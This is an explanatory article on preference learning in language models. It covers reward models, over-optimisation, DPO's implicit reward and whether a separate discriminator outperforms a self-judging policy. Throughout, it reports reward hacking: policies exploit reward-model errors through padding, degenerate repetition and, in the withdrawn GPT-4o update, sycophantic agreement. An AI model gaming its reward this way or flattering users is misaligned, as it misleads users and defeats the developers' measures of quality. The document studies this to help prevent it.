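# Separate discriminators, self-judging models and reward over-optimisation in preference learning

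## Policies, discriminators and how over-optimisation arises

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones people picked. Developers use it when quality is easier to recognise than to define by rules, as with summaries or conversational replies. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to write answers that score higher.

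In preference learning, the policy is the model that writes the answers and is being trained, and the discriminator scores or ranks those answers during training. In the classic arrangement, the discriminator is a second neural network, which must also be stored and run. In other arrangements, the policy does both jobs. Either way, the discriminator makes mistakes, and training the policy for high scores tends to produce answers that exploit them. Researchers disagree about whether a separate discriminator makes those mistakes harder to exploit, partly because "separate" can mean several things.

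### From preference pairs to a score

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical preference pair. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones, and the other vaguely mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first answer, and the dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

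Labellers compare the two answers rather than scoring each one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI experiment that tried scores from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training as labellers got used to whatever the current model was producing, so the team asked them to pick the best of four answers instead. Even then, the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on the sentiment and summarisation tasks, against 25% for random guessing.

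A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

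Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, but 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, which makes the update much larger. The formula assumes, for convenience, that a single scale underlies everyone's choices. Lambert describes this as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

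### One round of training

With a reward model in hand, the policy trains to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the model from which the policy started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For each answer the policy writes, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of the policy's probability of writing that answer divided by the reference's. Averaging the log ratio over many answers gives an estimate of the divergence, in nats. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If an answer scores 1.2, the policy is three times as likely as the reference to write it, and β is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11, and the score after the penalty is 1.09.

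The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, and it keeps the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it from a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

Their procedure still illustrates a full round of training well. They took a GPT-2 language model with 774 million parameters, sampled four answers to each prompt, and paid labellers to pick the best. To make the reward model, they copied the language model, replaced its final layer with a random one, and trained it for a single pass over the labels. A second copy of the language model became the policy. Over two million episodes, the policy wrote answers, received the reward model's score minus the penalty for each, and was updated in small steps towards answers that had received a higher reward than expected. The algorithm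 used for these updates, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each step. The team could then stop, or collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

In this procedure, the policy learns about human preferences only through the reward model. In the largest runs, the reward model was trained on 60,000 labels and scored two million answers.

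### What happens when the policy trains too long

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, it usually improves at first. Later its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers levels off and then drops. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and the behaviour behind it, earning reward through the reward model's errors, is called reward hacking. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the same course, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

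One public example of over-optimisation is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model agreed with nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release. It had scored well on offline benchmarks beforehand, and users in the trial had preferred it to the previous version.

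Studying over-optimisation properly requires plotting true quality against the score, but true quality is expensive to measure. Anthropic's early approach, which Lambert also describes, was to split its preference data in half and train a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with both.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined which answer was better. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against a proxy alone, without a KL penalty in most runs, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the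 gold model.

The proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, one formula fitted the gold curves well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Roughly, α measures how fast the policy gains at first and β measures how fast the gain erodes.

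With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 = 1, which is at d = 2.72, or about 7.4 nats of KL. It falls to zero at d = 7.39, where log d = α/β = 2. Beyond that point the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. The KL at the peak equals the d at which the gain reaches zero only because of the values chosen. The last column repeats the calculation with β = 0.4.

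| d | KL in nats | Gold gain, β = 0.5 | Gold gain, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 | 1.09 |

The last two columns differ much as a small proxy differs from a larger one. In the experiment, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, gold reward therefore peaked later and higher, but it still fell afterwards. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The experiment compared only these two policy sizes.

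Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed d(α − βd). They chose this form using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw, which is that its slope is infinite at the start of training. KL can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain.

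When the researchers restored the penalty in the training objective, the policy reached the same gold reward at any given KL as before, but stopped sooner. The penalty acted like early stopping and did not fix the proxy. The researchers warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the best-of-n formula to 14 openly available reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer can stand in for the gold reward. The wider the gap between a model's proxy curve and the true one, the worse the policies trained against it. *Lecture 9* identifies the KL penalty as the main practical control on over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far the policy should move to the number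 of comparisons, M. In its analysis, the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL. The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the square root of log M closely, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, and the paper leaves policy training to later work.

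Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula used for reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### Two sources of error

A reward model can be wrong about answers unlike its training data. Suppose longer answers were better in every pair the annotators saw. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, which ranks those pairs correctly. The policy then learns to write answers far longer than any in the data. The extra length no longer improves them, but their scores keep rising.

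A reward model can also misjudge ordinary answers because the preference data contains misleading correlations. Informative answers tend to be long, and if the reward model has learned to reward length rather than information, the policy can earn reward by padding its answers. Length is the standard example, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds formatting and sycophantic agreement.

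Gao and colleagues expect unfamiliar answers to account for most of the β term in their formula, and so for the eventual fall in gold reward. They connect misleading correlations and plain noise in the scores to the α term, because both make the climb shallower from the beginning. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, the share of each proxy gain that is real equals the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. With equal variances, half the gain is real. Because this share is always positive, well-behaved noise cannot by itself make the gold curve turn down.

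The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fresh labels on the policy's current answers let the reward model train on answers that were unfamiliar to it. Under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay constant and distances add up, splitting a run into k rounds with a new reward model each time adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward, but does not change the α part of the loss. If annotators keep preferring padded answers, new labels will repeat the mistake.

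In practice the errors make each other worse. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that learned rewards could look deceptively close to the true reward on the training data. Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy beyond that data to regions where the learned reward was falsely high.

### What "separate" can mean

In the simplest sense, a discriminator is separate if it has its own parameters, so a training step on the policy does not change it. This condition is weaker than it sounds. Ziegler and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the reward model, but both began as copies of the same GPT-2 model.

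The discriminator may also be trained on different labels from the policy. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes gold labels, which come from people or another source treated as the truth, from silver labels, which the discriminator assigns to new answers. The policy learns from both, but the discriminator learns only from gold labels, so it never trains on its own guesses. The paper also tests a version in which the policy serves as its own discriminator and so trains on silver labels it assigned itself.

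A frozen discriminator keeps fixed weights while the policy trains, whereas a live one is updated during training. In their summarisation runs, Ziegler's team retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit. They found fully continuous data collection so awkward that they recommended working in batches and freezing the reward model within each. If a copy of the policy saved before training serves as a frozen judge, the two start out identical but diverge as the policy trains.

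Finally, the discriminator may belong to a different model family, with a different architecture, pretraining data or developer. Two networks from the same family can make the same errors even if their weights are separate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined several reward models to make them harder to exploit. Groups whose members differed in their pretraining seeds, the random starting points of pretraining, did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacks still got past every member because all of them made similar errors. The 2022 experiment may have the same problem, since its gold model, proxies and policies were all GPT-3 models. Gao's team noted that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings.

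### One model in both roles

At least four designs let the policy's own weights supply the training signal, which makes them forms of self-judging.

- The policy and the reward model can share their layers and differ only in the last one. One output head predicts the next word and another gives the score. Ziegler's team tried this in 2019 and could not make it work.
- The policy's probabilities can serve as an implicit reward: β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer over the reference's. This is the quantity that appeared above as the penalty, read in the opposite direction. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rests on the fact that the best policy under the penalised objective encodes its reward in this way, up to a constant for each prompt.
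- A prompt can ask the model to grade answers. In one baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the base model reads a question, the available evidence and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. A "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The judge there is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point, so the sharing is only partial.
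- The model's own confidence can be the reward. Another baseline in the same paper draws several answers from the policy and rewards agreement among them, with no grading step.

Some designs fall between separate discriminators and self-judging models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate reward model but feeds it the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy produces its text.

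The argument for a separate discriminator is that it does not inherit the policy's errors. If training gives the policy an unjustified bias towards long answers, a discriminator with its own weights and labels does not pick up that bias and can still score those answers lower. Singhal and colleagues add that a model may need fewer labels to learn to assess answers than to learn to write them, which favours using scarce labels to train a dedicated discriminator.

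The case for sharing is that a judge built from the policy has the policy's knowledge and keeps up with it. Huang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was fitted to. Ziegler's team had also hoped that a shared network would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could never exploit it.

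## The policy as its own reward function in DPO

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without first building a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023). The subtitle is close to literal, because the probabilities a DPO-trained policy gives its answers also determine the rewards it assigns to them. The policy therefore has no separate discriminator.

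### Deriving the implicit reward

For a single prompt, write the penalised objective of ordinary RLHF as

J(π) = expected r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and ref is the reference model. Suppose someone already knows r. Take the reference's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

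Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

Substituting this expression for r in the objective leaves

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. This KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy for r. This alone has little practical use, because it is infeasible to sum over every possible text to find Z.

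DPO avoids the sum by working with comparisons. Two answers to the same prompt share the same β × log Z, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log(π(A)/ref(A)) − β × log(π(B)/ref(B)))

As before, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. The policy trains on the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but with the implicit reward β × log(π(y)/ref(y)) in place of the reward model's score.

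DPO merges the two stages of RLHF. It fits the policy to the labels directly, and the result is by construction the best policy for the reward it encodes. Reward hacking is still possible, even though the policy never searches for high scores from a fixed model, because every update to the policy also updates the reward. If training makes an answer twice as likely, its implicit reward rises by β × log 2 in the same step, whether or not anyone would like the answer, and DPO has no separate reward model to check it against.

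Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function can be written this way for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes a policy that can give any probability to any answer, which no real network can do.

In early tests on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Rafailov's team took this as initial evidence that DPO handles unfamiliar inputs at least as well as PPO. They also noticed a slight decline late in one dialogue experiment and asked whether over-optimisation had caused it.

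### One label and three answers

A small example shows how over-optimisation can arise. A prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the reference policy. The dataset contains one label, which marks A as preferred to B, and β is 1. The example compares two policies, P and Q.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
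| Probability under P | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Implicit reward under P | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Probability under Q | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Implicit reward under Q | −0.29 | −1.39 | 1.10 |

The implicit reward of A exceeds that of B by log 3, or 1.10, under both policies. Both therefore give the annotator's choice a probability of 75% and have a DPO loss of 0.29. P is presumably the policy the annotator wanted. Q produces A less often than the reference did and puts 60% of its probability on C, which nobody labelled.

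Q has moved further from the reference than P, with a KL divergence of 0.43 nats against 0.10. The DPO loss does not reflect this difference because it has no term that sums the divergence over all answers. The loss can also fall below 0.29. A policy that writes A 1% of the time, B 0.001% of the time and C otherwise has a loss of about 0.001, far lower than P's.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a general version of this. Their result covers datasets in which no answer appears in more than one pair, and policies with a free parameter for every answer. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero, as long as each chosen answer keeps some positive probability, however small. So nearly all the probability can end up on answers outside the dataset. Changing β affects how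 fast training approaches this outcome but not the outcome itself.

Real networks do not have a free parameter for every answer, so raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar ones. Measurements suggest that this only partly keeps training away from such extremes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers fell steadily under DPO, so other answers must have gained probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the chosen and rejected answers can both become less likely in a small Pythia model, even as the gap between them widens.

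Theory gives some idea of where the probability goes. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), it goes particularly to answers that were already likely before DPO began. Fisch and colleagues analysed a toy policy in which an answer's probability depends only on how often it uses each word. DPO moved probability from the chosen answer to strings repeating the word that most distinguishes that answer from the rejected one. The chosen answer lost probability fastest when the two answers were nearly identical.

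### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Finn and a new group of colleagues measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They tested DPO and two relatives, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three take the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, x, and differ in the loss they apply to it:

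- DPO uses −log σ(x), which keeps falling as the gap grows.
- IPO uses (x − 1)², which penalises a gap larger than 1 as well as a smaller one.
- SLiC uses the larger of 0 and 1 − x, which gives no further incentive once the gap reaches 1.

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They ran each combination of model and method at seven values of β, so that some policies could move much further from the reference than others. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset, and its preferences stood in for the gold reward.

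For all three methods, win rates rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference increased, then fell. Policies with a wide KL budget usually did best after about 25% of one pass through the data, and got worse over the rest of the pass as their KL kept rising. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well, so the law's fit is not strong evidence that these methods and reinforcement learning share a mechanism.

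Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference for a given β and began to deteriorate almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less and hardly over-optimised with IPO. An answer's length also predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the hump.

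The researchers checked how often each policy's implicit reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries, which is the most awkward finding for the idea that a policy can be its own reward model. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no better a guide, so a developer could not use it to tell when to stop training.

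The example with three answers suggests one reason. P and Q both rank A above B, so they are equally accurate, but they generate very different outputs.

A further reason is that the implicit reward measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed from the reference, not how likely the answer is. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, describe a pair in which the reference's log-probability for the rejected answer is 3 higher than for the chosen one. If training cuts that lead to 1 and β is 1, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 2, but the policy is still about 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer. DPO's weight on the pair has also dropped to 0.12 of its maximum, so further training on it does little to correct this. The paper cites earlier work in which the rankings by implicit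 reward and by probability agreed only about half the time after DPO.

Falling probabilities for chosen answers are not a reliable warning sign either. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before running DPO. The average implicit reward of those answers is then roughly the negative of the policy's divergence from the reference, so it must fall for the policy to change. In the Pythia experiments, win rates first rose as this average reward fell, and declined only later.

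### Why unlabelled answers escape the loss

The paper explains the hump with a proposition adapted from Hejna and colleagues. Each label can be written as a row of numbers, with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other answer. Each row picks out the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, and the loss depends on the policy only through these differences. Because there are far more possible answers than labels, many changes to the policy leave every difference unchanged.

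The proposition assumes that each prompt has at least one unlabelled answer and that some such change involves the labelled answers. The loss then has infinitely many minima that give weight to answers outside the data. Going from P to Q is a change of this kind. It halves the probabilities of A and B without changing their ratio, and the lost 0.4 has to go to C.

In the paper's example, one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes C 98% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B.

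A toy task tested whether training finds such solutions, using a small recurrent network that makes a series of three-way choices. The network first imitated three demonstrations, then trained on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside that pair, often concentrating it on a few. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently. One preference is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

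### Whether a separate reward model would do better

The paper contrasts this with standard RLHF, where a flaw in the reward does not pass so directly into the policy. This contrast is easy to overstate, because the ambiguity is in the data and a separate reward model has it too. If such a model is fitted to the same single label, only the gap between the scores of A and B affects its loss, so scores of 1.10, 0 and 0.69 for A, B and C fit the label exactly as well as scores of 1.10, 0 and 2.48. With β = 1, the optimal policy is P for the first set of scores and Q for the second. Q has a larger KL penalty than P, but the high score for C more than offsets it.

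A separate reward model does make the error visible earlier. Before training the policy, a team can sample answers from the reference model, which writes C one time in five, and notice that C scores suspiciously high. It can then ask an annotator to compare C with A and refit the reward model. If the annotator prefers A, the new pair adds 0.51 to the loss for the scores behind P and 1.61 to the loss for the scores behind Q, so refitting lowers C's score. Under DPO, C has a high implicit reward only once the policy already writes it often. The team can still sample from the policy, collect the same label and continue training, but the policy will already have changed.

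This advantage exists only if someone takes fresh samples. A reward model that nobody checks will steer the policy to Q just as surely. DPO can also use fresh samples. In its online version, the current policy writes new answers, people or a model label them, and training continues on the new pairs. If people label the answers, no reward model is needed, but a model that labels them is a discriminator, which again raises the question of whether it should be separate from the policy.

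In a theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) found that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on which of the policy and reward models is too limited to represent the truth. Online DPO can outperform both other methods when the policy and the reward model have the same limitations. They also constructed a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to learn a useful reward.

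### When the policy cannot express the right reward

More labels do not always help DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption that the policy can give any probability to any answer. A real network can produce only some combinations of probabilities, and so only some implicit rewards. The paper shows that DPO picks the available reward closest to the true one, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

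They illustrate this with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. The trained policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore lowers that of the second, and vice versa.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With β = 1, θ settles near 1 and the probabilities become roughly 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with unlimited labels, accurate preferences and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons had been between the first answer and the second, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction.

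Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here because its reward model does not share the policy's constraint. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it can learn all three rewards. Training the policy on them lowers θ, because the second answer has a higher reward than the first. This is a stronger argument for a separate reward model than the one about unlabelled answers, but it holds only if the reward model learns accurately, and a reward model is also a network with limits.

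Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a fix that needs no reward model. It adds an adjustable number for each answer in the dataset to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. A constraint limits these numbers to changes in reward that would not alter RLHF's result. On MMLU-Pro, a test of hard questions across many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B got 25.4% right before preference training. After training on general preference data, it got 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on pairs from MMLU-Pro itself, it got 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

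### Distillation and other repairs

Fisch and colleagues restore the separate reward model but still avoid reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the preference pairs, then train the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards for any two answers matches the gap between the reward model's scores. The loss is the squared difference between these two gaps. Because the target gap is finite, the loss doesn't push the probability of a rejected answer to zero. They prove that this distillation gives the same policy as RLHF if it uses pairs that cover every possible answer.

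Coverage matters in the example too. If the reward model scores A, B and C at 1.10, 0 and 0.69, distilling on only the pair A and B cannot distinguish P from Q, because both match the reward gap. On the pair A and C, P still matches exactly, while Q has a squared error of 3.2. Fisch and colleagues suggest reusing the labelled pairs for distillation. This stops the gap from growing without limit but does not constrain unlabelled answers. Scoring additional answers with the reward model would constrain them without new human labels, since the model can score any text, but its scores could be wrong.

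Their main experiment tested biased labels. A gold reward model relabelled the Reddit summaries, and the researchers picked training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. They trained small PaLM 2 policies on each set and scored the results with the gold model.

When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. The best method used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, and matched the policy to the closest one on each example. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model worked best. DPO with an added KL penalty but no reward model did not perform as well as the distillation methods, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model itself.

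Little of this advantage remained without the artificial bias. On a dataset of helpful dialogues, a Gemini model preferred the five-model policy to the starting policy 65.8% of the time, against 64.2% for DPO. Head to head, distillation from a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of comparisons. The large gains came when the researchers knew the bias and built reward models to offset it, while training a separate reward model on the same labels made much less difference.

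Importance sampling keeps a single model and changes how much each pair counts. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) observe that DPO implicitly penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Early in training, this penalty behaves like the KL term in RLHF. But the two are equivalent only when answers are sampled from the current policy. DPO's answers come from the reference model, so the penalty weakens as the policy diverges from it.

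IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, π(A)/ref(A) × π(B)/ref(B), capped to prevent extreme values. In the example, the weight would be 0.75 under P and 0.19 under Q. As the policy moves away from the labelled answers, their weight shrinks and training slows to a stop.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B. For the summaries, a gold reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. DPO and most earlier fixes peaked after 30 to 40% of the data, then declined. At a low β, IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, and its KL divergence levelled off at roughly 30 nats. On helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general instructions, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8% and a rival method, χ-PO, 6.9%. Nguyen and colleagues liken the effect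 to early stopping, and the KL penalty behaved the same way in Gao's experiments. Reweighting adds no information about answers that nobody labelled, so it limits over-optimisation without correcting the implicit reward.

Yuan and colleagues instead propose HyPO, which treats the reference as neutral when it prefers the rejected answer, so the pair keeps its influence until the policy ranks the answers correctly. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following. The method addresses the mismatch between reward and probability, but it still only compares labelled answers.

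*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents PEPO, a DPO-like method with a proof that it avoids over-optimisation. PEPO produces a procedure that samples answers efficiently but does not give their probabilities in closed form, so the implicit reward cannot be read from them as it can in DPO.

### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

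If the implicit reward generalised as well as an ordinary reward model's score, a DPO-trained model could label new answers and a separate reward model would add little. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of model on the same preference data, starting from the same Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked pairs of answers correctly.

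On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the answers changed, to ones written by a different model. The change in answers matters most for over-optimisation, since training the policy changes the answers it writes.

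*RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, finds a gap in the same direction. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model scores 55.4 on average, compared with 61.9 for InternLM2-7B-Reward, an explicit model, and 70.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. These are finished models from different developers with different training data, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the type of reward than Lin's.

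It is less clear why explicit reward models rank answers more accurately. Lin and colleagues note that an implicit reward is limited by the model's ability to generate text, and writing a good answer may be harder than recognising one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks at how implicit and explicit models compute their rewards. It finds that the gaps earlier theory identified between DPO and RLHF may explain differences between the resulting policies, but not the difference in ranking accuracy.

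Lin's team also tested whether the difference affects the policy. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then ran two further rounds in which a reward model labelled new answers from the current policy. On AlpacaEval, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9% before any preference training and 10.1% after DPO. With labels from the explicit reward model, it rose to 13.6% after the first further round and 13.9% after the second. With labels from the DPO policy's implicit reward, it rose to 11.0% and then 11.1%.

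This experiment used one small model, and it changed both how the discriminator computed its scores and whether it was a separate model. These two changes need not go together, since D2PO trains its separate discriminator with DPO.

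## The direct test: a separate discriminator against the policy's own scores

Lin and colleagues changed the kind of reward that labelled the policy's new answers, but they fixed that reward before the extra rounds began and collected no further labels. Singhal and colleagues studied a setting closer to ongoing development, in which small numbers of gold labels keep arriving while the policy trains. Their method, discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), uses each gold label to train both the policy and a discriminator, which then labels many more answers without further annotation. They also tried dropping the discriminator and labelling with the policy's implicit reward, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. This comparison is the most direct test of whether the discriminator should be separate.

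### How D2PO uses a gold label

The policy and the discriminator both start by training on the same 1,600 labelled pairs, whose answers did not come from the policy being trained. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator scores both answers in each pair, and the higher score decides which one counts as preferred. This produces the silver labels.
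3. The policy takes DPO updates on these pairs.
4. At intervals, the gold source labels a few of the policy's recent pairs.
5. The discriminator trains on the gold labels alone and goes back to labelling the policy's answers.

The published code defaults to 16 gold labels for every 256 policy samples, and the discriminator makes four passes over each new batch of gold labels. It runs as a separate program that receives answers and returns scores, so any model that can score an answer can serve as the discriminator.

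The code can choose the pairs for gold labelling at random or by taking those on which the discriminator is least confident. The two rules worked about equally well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) later compared selection rules for online DPO, with the prompts, starting policy and labelling budget held fixed, and found that random selection was hard to beat.

### Tasks, models and budgets

In four of the tasks, a simple program or formula computes the gold reward. The gold labels are therefore free and exact, so the researchers could check the discriminator's accuracy at any point in training.

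- Word Collector counts how many words from a fixed list appear in an answer of at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The maximum is 30.
- Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in an answer.
- Contrastive Distillation asks for continuations of openings such as "The county seat and largest city is". It rewards text that a larger language model finds more probable than a smaller one does.
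- Math asks for a step-by-step evaluation of a nested arithmetic expression. In the paper's examples, correct working earns 0 and mistakes earn negative scores.

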